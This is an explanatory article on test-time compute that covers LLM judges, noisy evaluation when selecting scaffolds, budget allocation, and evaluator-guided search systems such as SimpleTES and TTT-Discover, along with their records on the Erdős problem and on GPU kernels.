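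Comparing every pair in a pool of 100 candidates would take 4,950 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, then compare all of them with only the few that did best, which takes 585 comparisons if those few number five. A knockout tournament needs only 99. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses one in which several judges, each looking at a different aspect of the solutions, vote on every match. *FUSE* (2026) points out that counting all judges' votes equally gives too much weight to any judges who are much worse than the others.

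Taking the majority of repeated judgments, like taking a majority vote among answers, helps if the judge is usually right about a pair and hurts if it is usually wrong. On a set of difficult pairs, Zhao and colleagues found that taking a majority of five judgments raised o1-Preview's accuracy from 84.5% to 92% but lowered GPT-4o's from 43.2% to 35.4%. GPT-4o was already less accurate than chance, and repetition made its errors more consistent.

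Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much bias and variance each contribute to a judge's errors. If a judge misranks a pair with probability p, they split this error into a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), which add up to p. The variance is zero whenever the judge always ranks the pair the same way, even if that ranking is wrong, but the squared bias is zero only if the judge always ranks the pair correctly.

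Buvanesh and colleagues had two models, with 4 and 20 billion parameters, write 128 candidates for each problem in mathematics, coding and puzzle benchmarks, and then judge their own work. They compared scoring candidates alone, in pairs, and in random groups of four, at equal dollar cost. Groups of four raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points in mathematics and puzzles but made little difference in coding.

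Extra judging reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Even with groups of four, accuracy remained on average 14.3 points below coverage. Extrapolating from their measurements, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as compute grows. More opinions from the same judge will not remove the errors caused by bias, but a different judge might, or a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

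### How noise picks the wrong winner

Random errors matter more when a system has many candidates to choose from. Suppose a developer has a hundred AI systems that are all equally good, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. The developer scores each one once on 30 questions. The standard deviation of a score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. The highest of a hundred such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the apparent winner scores about 82%. On new questions, it will get 60% like all the others.

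If the developer scores every system ten times and the results are independent, the standard deviation falls to 2.8 points. The apparent winner then scores about 67%, which is still too high, but by much less.

The extra scoring also makes it easier to find a system that really is better. If one of the hundred has a true accuracy of 70%, it comes first only about one time in ten after a single scoring, but more than 80% of the time after ten. In this case, scoring each system ten times is far more useful than adding another 900 systems, which would make it more likely that a worse system comes first by luck.

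Repeated runs of the test are probably not fully independent. If a system always gets the same 18 questions right, it scores 60% every time, so repeating the test adds no information and the developer needs more questions instead.

### Agent scaffolds that won by luck

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found this problem in the automated design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that decide which calls to make to a model and how to combine the answers. A language model writes many scaffolds, and the developer tests each one and uses the best. Testing a scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so developers keep the tests small.

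Gideoni and colleagues compared two elaborate systems for designing scaffolds, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a simple method that drew 50 scaffolds independently from a model. All the scaffolds used the small model GPT-4.1-nano to answer questions. Each method chose the scaffold that scored best on the 2024 AIME over three evaluations of the whole exam. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 exam.

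The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the 2024 exam to the 2025 exam. For comparison, the team also tested scaffolds that take a majority vote of five or ten answers. Their accuracy fell by only about 5 points, probably because the 2025 exam was harder, and they beat every automatically designed winner on that exam. When the team evaluated the winners ten more times on the 2024 exam, the winners scored lower than they had during the search.

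Luck could account for most of the extra fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations of each question. That implies a standard deviation of a little over 2 points with three evaluations. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is.

The noise also hid how little the elaborate search had achieved. With ten evaluations, the chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the simple method's was 49%. (The same paper compares search methods on mathematical bounds, where a program can compute each score exactly and this problem doesn't arise.)

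### Cheap screening before costly confirmation

A short test is enough to remove most of the worst candidates, since the developer doesn't need to know exactly how bad they are. This leaves more of the budget for comparing the best. Gideoni and colleagues suggest evaluating every scaffold on a small set and then re-evaluating the top 20% on a larger one, which they estimate costs half as much as using the larger set for everything. With this change and a more robust way of comparing the results, the simple method found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 exam than all the earlier winners and about as well as a majority vote of ten.

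*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluation has two uses in such a search. Rough scores may be enough for guiding the next proposals, but choosing the final scaffold requires more precision.

The EvalAlloc method tests the first ten scaffolds on all 300 available tasks. It then picks 54 tasks that some scaffolds pass and others fail, since a task that every scaffold passes doesn't show which is better. Each later scaffold runs on those 54 tasks and six others, and a statistical model estimates how it would have done on all 300. In a search with 80 proposals, this takes 30% as many evaluations as testing every scaffold on all 300 tasks.

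At the end, EvalAlloc uses successive halving. It tests all the scaffolds on a first set of 30 tasks, then the best 30 scaffolds on 60 tasks, the best 15 of those on 120, and the last eight on all 300. It reuses earlier results, so it runs each scaffold only on tasks that scaffold hasn't yet attempted.

Testing every scaffold on the same tasks makes comparisons more precise because the scaffolds' results are usually correlated. If two scaffolds' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.8, using the same tasks reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by 80%. Getting the same precision with separate random tasks for each scaffold would take five times as many tasks per scaffold.

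Luo and colleagues ran this method in ShinkaEvolve and in a similar system, AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of question answering, fact checking and instruction following. The table gives average test scores out of 100 and the number of evaluations used, as a share of the number needed to test every proposal on all 300 tasks.

| Evaluation plan | ShinkaEvolve score | ShinkaEvolve cost | AdaEvolve score | AdaEvolve cost |
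|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation, use the last scaffold | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| Successive halving at the end only | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| 20% of tasks, then all for the best | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| All tasks for every scaffold | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

EvalAlloc had the highest average in both systems with about half the evaluations of full testing. Its lead over full testing is small, and each average comes from only three runs per benchmark, with a standard deviation between runs of as much as 8 points on one benchmark. The results are therefore stronger evidence that EvalAlloc saves evaluations than that it improves scores. With ShinkaEvolve, it saved a smaller share of tokens than of evaluations, using about 65% as many tokens as full testing, partly because the better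 scaffolds tend to use more tokens per task.

Evaluation at the end alone recovered most of the benefit in ShinkaEvolve but less than half of it in AdaEvolve. When Luo and colleagues removed the final selection stage from EvalAlloc, the average in ShinkaEvolve fell by 1.7 points. Choosing the shared tasks at random lowered it by 2.9 points.

### When a check is worth its price

The same reasoning applies when a definitive test exists but is expensive. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers a system that can write and roughly score a candidate at low cost, then decide whether to run a test that is always right. The aim is to find one correct candidate at the lowest expected cost.

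If the system knows how likely a candidate with each score is to pass, the best policy is a simple threshold. It tests a candidate when its chance of passing, h, is above a value τ that satisfies

(cost of a test) × (average of max(h − τ, 0)) = τ × (cost of a candidate)

The average is over all the candidates the model might write. The expected total cost is then the cost of a test divided by τ.

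For example, suppose writing and scoring a candidate costs 1 cent and a test costs 20 cents. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 2% chance. The equation gives τ = 1/3, so the system should test only the high-scoring candidates. On average, it writes 20 candidates and tests two to find one that passes, for a total of 60 cents. Testing every candidate would cost about $3.09.

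If a test costs a tenth of a cent instead, the threshold falls to 0.6% and the system should test everything. Screening is worthwhile only when the final test is expensive compared with writing another candidate.

In practice, these probabilities are unknown and differ from problem to problem. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose ADAP, a method that assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It works in rounds, with a budget that roughly doubles each time. In each round, it writes more candidates and tests those with the highest scores, stopping when one passes. They prove that ADAP uses, in expectation, at most 154 times the resources of the best policy with full knowledge of the probabilities. The bound is loose but holds for every problem the model can solve, however hard.

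ADAP did far better than the bound in experiments. They compared it with fixed plans, which write the same number of candidates and test the same number of them on every problem. Of the fixed plans that always found a correct candidate, the most efficient used 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. A fixed plan has to be large enough for the hardest problem, so it does more work than the easy ones need. The experiments included only problems for which the model had written at least one correct candidate. ADAP never stops on a problem the model cannot solve, so a developer would have to add a compute limit.

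## How does search guided by an evaluator work, and what has it discovered with open models?

Most methods in the last section choose among candidates that a model generated without the scores of earlier ones in its prompt. Guided search adds those scores to later prompts, so they can help improve new candidates as well as rank existing ones.

Two Google DeepMind systems made this approach well known. FunSearch, from 2023, stored short programs with their scores, showed a language model some of the better ones, and asked for a new version. One of its programs builds a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each dimension, with no three points in a line. The largest previously known set had 496. FunSearch used a fairly small model and needed millions of samples.

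AlphaEvolve, from 2025, rewrites whole programs instead of one short function. It uses several of Google's much stronger Gemini models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms that the system optimized now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

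AlphaEvolve left open whether such a search needs a frontier model. Two projects in 2026 ran one with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight reasoning models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The names refer to total parameters, in billions, but the larger model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller one about 3.6 billion, so the larger needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic.

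### One step of SimpleTES

Ye and colleagues built SimpleTES to scale the loop of proposing, evaluating and refining. It leaves the model's weights fixed during the search. The user supplies a starting program, an evaluator that returns a score, and a text instruction. For the sorting routine from the first section, the user would supply an existing routine, the test program that times it, and a request for something faster.

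The search consists of several *trajectories*, each with its own history of scored attempts. The code repository from WILL describes what happens at each step of a trajectory:

1. A selection rule picks useful attempts from the trajectory's history.
2. The system builds a prompt from them.
3. The model writes K candidates.
4. The evaluator runs each candidate in an isolated process and scores it.
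5. The system adds the best of the K candidates to the history.

If C trajectories run side by side for L steps each, the number of evaluator calls is approximately

N = C × L × K

The two simpler methods from earlier sections are special cases of this system. With 64 trajectories, one step and one candidate per step, it does plain repeated sampling. With one trajectory and 64 steps, it revises one solution 64 times.

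Trajectories can run in parallel, as can the K candidates within a step, but the L steps of a trajectory must run one after another, so a large L is practical only if each test is quick.

Machine Heart's *Open‑Source Models Dominate 21 Scientific Discovery Tasks with SimpleTES*, a news article about the paper, gives the settings as C = 32, L = 100 and K = 16, for a total of 51,200 evaluator calls on one problem.

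### Two ways to use 64 evaluations

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether it is harder to find the right approach or to work out its details. Suppose the programmer has 64 test runs for the sorting routine. A wide split might use eight trajectories with two steps each and four candidates per step. A deep split might use two trajectories with 16 steps each and two candidates per step.

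Suppose each trajectory keeps the same approach throughout, and one trajectory in four has an approach that can beat the existing routine. Also suppose each new candidate has a 30% chance of improving on the best so far in its trajectory. A step with four candidates then has a 76% chance of producing an improvement, compared with 51% for a step with two.

| Split | At least one trajectory has a good approach | Success if two improvements are enough | Success if six are necessary |
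|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: C = 8, L = 2, K = 4 | 90% | 71% | 0% |
| Deep: C = 2, L = 16, K = 2 | 44% | 44% | 40% |

The wide split will probably find a good approach but leaves only two steps to develop it. The deep split leaves plenty of steps, but more than half the time it uses them all on approaches that don't work.

Increasing K makes each step more reliable but leaves room for fewer trajectories or steps. With K = 1, every poor draft goes into the history and may end up in a later prompt. However, a large K also makes it more likely that a draft wins because of noise in its score, and the next prompts will then build on that draft.

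In a study that used about 4,000 GPU hours, Lin and colleagues found that width mattered more in equation discovery than any other choice about how to divide the budget. This may not hold for other problems, such as optimizing a GPU program, which often involves a long series of small changes that each depend on the last. According to Machine Heart, Ye and colleagues still tune C, L and K by hand. If a developer tries several splits before settling on one, the real evaluation budget is larger than N.

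The system also doesn't have to send every proposal to the evaluator. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) adds a step to SimpleTES that uses past experience to select proposals before verification. It tested this on five scientific tasks with the model Kimi-K3, using four trajectories, 40 proposals per step and 10 steps. On all five, the modified version reached the original's final score with fewer verified proposals and then exceeded it. (The modified version also changed how the model generates ideas, so selection may not deserve all the credit.)

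### Choosing which attempts go into the next prompt

After 50 steps, a trajectory has 50 scored attempts, and the selection rule determines which of them are shown to the model. If the rule always picks the best one, the search may keep making small changes to a routine that has no room for improvement. Choosing at random wastes prompts on bad routines.

A common compromise is PUCT, a rule that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo used to decide which moves to explore. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the paper that introduced the system TTT-Discover, gives a version for discovery problems. Each earlier attempt gets the value

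Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

and the search builds on the attempt with the highest value. Q is the best score of any candidate that the search has produced from this attempt, or the attempt's own score if there are none. P is larger for attempts that rank higher by score. T is the number of times the search has built on any attempt, and n is how many of those times it built on this one or its descendants. The constant c sets how much the rule favors neglected attempts.

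For example, suppose T is 24. Routine A has Q = 0.90 and P = 0.5, and the search has built on it 20 times. Routine B has Q = 0.85 and P = 0.3, and the search has built on it only twice. With c = 0.5, A scores 0.96 and B scores 1.10, so the search builds on B next. With c = 0.1, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.90, so the search builds on A.

Game programs usually define Q as the average result of a move. TTT-Discover uses the maximum because a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. If 63 attempts from the same starting point fail and the 64th sets a record, the failures don't lower that starting point's Q.

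SimpleTES can use PUCT, but the paper's preferred rule is a related one called RPUCG. WILL describes RPUCG as a stronger selector with "DAG-aware value propagation". A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a family tree in which a child can have any number of parents. This suits the search because one prompt can contain several earlier attempts, all of which may have contributed to the new candidate.

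Value propagation means that credit for a good candidate flows back to the attempts behind it. Suppose a slow routine contains a clever way to compare three numbers, and the model combines it with a fast routine to set a new record. Judged by its own time, the slow routine looks worthless. With credit from its descendant, it remains available for later prompts. (The repository's default is a simpler rule called "balance", which WILL considers more conservative.)

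Even with a good selection rule, a long history can fill up with variations on one idea. A restart deals with this by beginning a new search from the best solution so far, without the earlier attempts that led to it.

Restarting is also risky because every new trajectory begins from the same idea. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* argues that starting from the best known solution might keep the model from exploring a very different and more promising direction, so TTT-Discover usually starts from an empty solution.

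### Training the model during the search

SimpleTES stores the results of its search only in the histories. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and each prompt includes only as much of the history as fits. TTT-Discover also changes the model's weights during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* compares a fixed model to a student who can never internalize the new ideas behind an assignment.

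The system runs 50 training steps with gpt-oss-120b. At each step, the PUCT rule picks starting points for eight groups, and the model writes 64 candidates from each, or 512 in total. The evaluator scores them all, and the system then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the model more likely to write candidates like the best ones. After 50 steps and 25,600 candidates, the system returns the best candidate it found, and the trained model doesn't need to be good at any other task.

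Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to raise its average score, which is the wrong goal here because only the best solution matters. Suppose the fastest known GPU program takes 2,000 microseconds. A model that usually fails but occasionally writes a program that takes 1,900 microseconds would set a record, even though its average score would be much lower than that of a model that matches the 2,000-microsecond record every time.

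TTT-Discover therefore weights each candidate by an exponential of its reward R:

weight = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over candidates from the same starting point)

Training encourages candidates with a weight above 1 and discourages those with a weight below 1. If four candidates have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and β is 5, their weights are 0.02, 0.28, 0.28 and 3.42. Training therefore encourages only the best candidate and discourages the middle two, whereas a method that compares each reward with the average would treat those two as neutral. The full formula has another term, omitted here, that keeps the model from moving too far from its original behavior.

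Choosing β is difficult because too large a value early on makes training unstable, while too small a value later leaves the differences between good candidates too slight to learn from. TTT-Discover adjusts β separately for each starting point by limiting how far an update can shift the model.

A run costs about $500 on Tinker, a commercial training service, assuming the model writes an average of 16,000 tokens per candidate. That is 2 cents per candidate, including training. At that price, the 51,200 candidates of a full SimpleTES run would cost about $1,000, though SimpleTES does no training.

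TTT-Discover beat the best human results on these four problems:

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| GPU program, A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | 2,198 μs |
| GPU program, H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Cleaning up single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For every problem, the researchers also drew 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b and ran OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same number. Using the same model and number of candidates for each method makes this a better control than most work in this area has. However, only TTT-Discover used compute for training, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing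 its answer.

Ye and colleagues also trained models on search histories, but after the search. According to Machine Heart, they kept only the trajectories with the best final results and trained on each one in full, instead of rewarding each step for its own score. This matters because a step that makes the routine slower can still introduce an idea that a later step needs. The trained models searched more efficiently on problems they had seen and, on new problems, found solutions that the original models had failed to find.

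So a large evaluation budget can produce a better base model as well as a better solution. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model during the search and uses it for guidance. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model guided the much larger GLM.

### Faster algorithms

Ye and colleagues applied SimpleTES to 21 problems in six domains: quantum circuit compilation, GPU programs, algorithm engineering, mathematical analysis, combinatorial constructions and data science. They report state-of-the-art solutions with the gpt-oss models.

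One of the algorithms they sped up is LASSO, a standard statistical method for fitting an equation to data with many variables. It penalizes the size of the coefficients, which reduces many of them to exactly zero and leaves a simpler equation. Statisticians usually want the solutions for a range of penalties, called the regularization path, and finding them takes a lot of computing on large datasets.

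Machine Heart reports that the new solver was 2.17 times as fast as glmnet, a widely used expert-written package, and 14 times as fast as the version in the sklearn software library. Its errors were at most one in a million. According to *Dream-RSI* (2026), which tested a different search system on the same task, the SimpleTES solver switches between two existing algorithms depending on the problem's dimensions. One, LARS, moves along the path between successive points where a variable enters or leaves the equation. The other adjusts one coefficient at a time until the solution settles.

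So this discovery is a better combination and implementation of known methods, the kind of improvement that an evaluator can find by timing complete runs. How much it helps a particular user will depend on the data, which an average can hide. *Dream-RSI* gives an example. With one of its two models, its solver was faster on average than the one from a simpler search, but the whole gain came from a single dataset, and it was slower on the other five.

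SimpleTES also improved the routing of quantum circuits. Many quantum chips can operate on two qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) only if they are neighbors, so the compiler must insert extra gates that swap qubits until the right ones are next to each other. Each extra gate adds time and errors. Ye and colleagues report that their routing policies reduced this overhead by 24.5%.

The size of the saving depends on which router it is measured against. Machine Heart also reports a saving of 21.7% over SABRE, a common routing method, and 14.9% over LightSABRE, an improved version of SABRE. Savings can also vary by chip. *Circuit compilation in the quspect quantum SDK* (2026), which uses the SimpleTES router as one of its benchmarks, tested another search-based routing scheme on several devices. That scheme inserted 49% fewer swaps than LightSABRE on a 20-qubit IBM chip, but 11% more on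 the larger Heron chip. A saving on one set of circuits and chips may therefore not carry over to others.

### A record in mathematics

The Erdős minimum overlap problem has no such difficulty, because its score is a mathematical fact. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1955. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. Subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as rarely as possible.

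With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because their four differences are all distinct. For large n, the lowest possible count for the most frequent difference is about a constant times n, and nobody knows the exact constant.

A candidate solution is a step function, which describes how densely one group fills each part of the range. Every valid step function proves an upper bound on the constant, and a computer can calculate that bound, so the evaluator's score is the true objective. Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) lists the records up to March 2026, and Ye and colleagues added the latest one in the table.

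| Record | Date | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Haugland | 2016 | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | June 2025 | 0.380924 |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | 0.380876 |
| Together AI | March 2026 | 0.380871 |
| SimpleTES | April 2026 | 0.380869 |

The improvements since 2016 total 0.000058, of which TTT-Discover contributed 0.000048 and SimpleTES 0.000002. The best lower bound is 0.379005, so four AI records have together closed about 3% of the gap between Haugland's result and that bound.

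Some of the progress may also come from using step functions with more pieces. Haugland's had 51 pieces and AlphaEvolve's had 95, while TTT-Discover's and Together AI's had 600. More pieces allow a tighter bound, but they also give the search more numbers to optimize.

People contribute to such records by choosing a form of the problem that a program can optimize. This contribution can be large. For example, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that randomly sampled programs matched AlphaEvolve on two of nine problems.

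### What the frontier-model baselines were

SimpleTES outperformed different frontier-model baselines on different problems. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists several of these baselines. In Wizwand's *GPU Kernel Optimization on TriMul Local Triton 3.6.0*, the problem is to optimize a GPU program for TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures. *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039* covers a contest in which programmers write approximate solutions to a hard optimization problem.

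| System | Models | TriMul runtime (lower is better) | Contest score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES | gpt-oss-120b for TriMul, gpt-oss-20b for the contest | 1.122 ms | 567,503 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, trained during the search | 1.164 ms | 567,057 |
| K-Search | GPT-5.2 and Gemini | 1.154 ms | |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several | | 558,026 |
| Best entry with no model listed | | 1.131 ms | 566,997 |

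On a third problem, a matrix multiplication on a GPU, Wizwand lists a runtime of 440 for SimpleTES with gpt-oss-120b and 747 for CUDA Agent, which used the model Seed-1.6.

We cannot tell from the reported budgets whether the frontier models would have won with as many trials as gpt-oss had. TTT-Discover used 25,600 candidates, and SimpleTES used about twice as many if Machine Heart's settings apply to these problems. Wizwand's tables give no budget for K-Search, ShinkaEvolve or CUDA Agent.

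The margins on the first two problems are also small. On TriMul, SimpleTES was 2.8% faster than K-Search and less than 1% faster than the best entry without a model. Ye and colleagues recorded 1.137 milliseconds for SimpleTES under an older version of Triton, the language these GPU programs are written in. The difference between that time and 1.122 milliseconds is larger than SimpleTES's lead over the best entry without a model. In the contest, SimpleTES scored 1.7% more than ShinkaEvolve but only 0.08% more than TTT-Discover.

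TriMul is still fairly good evidence that more evaluation can outperform a stronger base model, because GPT-5.2 is clearly stronger than gpt-oss-120b and K-Search is itself a search system. The Erdős problem is weaker evidence, even though the record is more certain, because gpt-oss-120b may well have been the better model for a mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve originally used Gemini 2.0 models, which were older than gpt-oss and did much less reasoning before answering.

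SimpleTES achieved its contest result with gpt-oss-20b and no change to the weights, while TTT-Discover used the larger gpt-oss-120b and trained it during the search. With perhaps twice as many candidates, the smaller fixed model matched the larger one. The best human entry is less useful for comparing effort, because the human competitors had only the time the contest allowed.

### A larger model or a longer search

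Running two models in the same search is a better way to separate the model's effect from the search's. Ye and colleagues did something close to this for a different kind of quantum computer, in which the qubits are individual atoms. The machine can move the atoms, and the compiler has to plan these movements so that the program runs as quickly as possible.

Wizwand's *Quantum architecture compilation on 36-circuit benchmark suite Combined* gives results for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, and gpt-oss-120b with restarts from the best solution. The table shows the change in execution time relative to a baseline compiler, so negative numbers are improvements. The figures for state preparation and arithmetic circuits come from the same site.

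| Circuits | gpt-oss-20b, first search | gpt-oss-120b, first search | gpt-oss-120b with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +0.2% | −11.6% | −33.2% |
| State preparation | +11.6% | +20.8% | −14.0% |
| Arithmetic | +30.3% | +4.9% | −25.2% |

On the full set, only the larger model improved on the baseline. After the first search, its compilers had execution times 12% shorter than the small model's, and the restarts then cut execution times by another 24%. More search therefore made a bigger difference than the larger model did.

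The restarts also used more compute, however. The label "best-restart-3" suggests three restarts. If each took as much compute as the first search, the total was four times as large, in exchange for that 24%. The larger model needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as the smaller one, so its 12% was arguably the better bargain. (It does need far more memory.)

The results for the two groups of circuits are less consistent. On state preparation, the larger model's first search did worse than the small model's, and both did worse than the baseline, so the overall improvement must have come from other circuits. A single search can easily produce a compiler that suits only some circuits, and these numbers don't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs of the same search.

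The comparison didn't include a run of gpt-oss-20b with the same restarts, which would have shown whether extra search can make up for the smaller model. It might have caught up, or it might have restarted three times from a solution it couldn't improve.

### Outperforming a record and outperforming a model

These results best support the last of the four comparisons in the first section, the comparison with the best result known from any source. The Erdős bound is the clearest case because anyone can recalculate it. The speed records matter more to practitioners but depend on hardware, software versions and test data.

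These results also show somewhat more than that many attempts can beat a single answer, because K-Search, ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve run searches too. An open model with a large evaluation budget was enough to compete with frontier models inside other search systems. That alone is useful to a laboratory that wants to run its own model.

These results don't establish that more evaluation beats a stronger model at equal cost. TTT-Discover's result cost $500, but there is no comparable price here for the frontier-model systems. Only the neutral-atom experiment compares two models in the same loop. The larger model did better on the full set of circuits, but both models are open and neither is close to the frontier.

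The choice of problems also favors the search. According to Machine Heart, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleTES relies on fast, reliable evaluators, and that pass-or-fail feedback, as in theorem proving, may give it too little guidance. A nearly correct proof usually gets the same score as a hopeless one. TTT-Discover likewise focuses on problems with continuous scores, where even a 1% improvement shows in the score and the model can build on it.

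## How much of the gain comes from the search method?

When a system such as SimpleTES beats a record, the gain may come from the number of candidates it tested, its rules for choosing what to try next, or how people posed the problem. In the sorting example, the programmer might get a faster routine by running 2,000 tests instead of 200, by choosing more carefully which old routines to include in the next prompt, or by allowing a separate routine for each list length. Only the extra tests count as more evaluation. To separate these causes, an experiment must change one and hold the others fixed. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026.

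### Simple methods at the same price

Besides their scaffold experiment, Gideoni and colleagues compared search methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had attempted. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

The simplest method sampled programs independently from the model and kept the best one. A slightly more complex method worked in generations. Each prompt for new programs included a random selection of earlier ones that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. The third method, ShinkaEvolve, has tens of settings of its own and produced 500 to 800 generations of programs on the same budget.

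Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table shows four of the problems. In the Heilbronn problem, the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The kissing number is the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping.

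| Problem | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

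Two of the problems in each count are exact ties, and the team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. So the experiment can't reliably rank the three methods, but a large advantage for the elaborate one looks unlikely at this budget. AlphaEvolve's 593 is far better than any of their results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, and nobody outside Google can tell which of these mattered.

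Feedback from earlier attempts mattered more in machine learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours. The sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two.

### A better-posed problem

On the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. With another $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first. Search was still needed to find the new solution, but the simplest method did as well as the most elaborate.

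Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing (fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii) contains expert advice on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Those are few runs, but if a paper gives its own system expert advice and compares it with a rival that has a plain prompt, the effect of the advice could easily look like the effect of a better algorithm.

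A bad starting point can also hold a search back. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) includes a problem about sets of integers. The usual starting program looks only at integers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and may contain integers in the millions. All the paper's search methods got stuck at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A run whose prompt described what good solutions look like reached 99%, though it also used a different model and a longer time limit.

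### What the extra machinery adds

Beck and colleagues also tested perhaps the simplest way to use scores. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the highest-scoring edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. With the same number of model responses, this method beat independent sampling on circle packing and the Erdős minimum overlap problem, but made no significant difference on the problem about sets.

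On the Erdős problem, the team then tried features of more elaborate systems, such as keeping several good programs, adding deliberately different ones, and running isolated subpopulations. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test of the same idea. They started with the rule of always editing the best program so far, then added, step by step, the parts of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search. They ran the resulting 30 versions on three mathematical problems with four models, making more than 3.1 million attempts in total.

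The best version overall picked a random earlier program 20% of the time, but its advantage was far from significant after correction for the number of versions tested (p = 0.68). The complete OpenEvolve recipe ranked last. Some versions helped on particular problems, especially Heilbronn triangles, and hurt on others.

Nobody knows in advance which search rule will suit a problem, so Gupta and colleagues started twelve searches with different rules. They kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one for the last quarter, which adds up to the equivalent of five full runs. This approach scored an average of 85.75 out of 100, compared with 84.35 for five runs of the simple rule.

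The choice of model could matter far more than this. The table gives the average best score from five runs with the simple rule.

| Model | Attempts per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangles | Second autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

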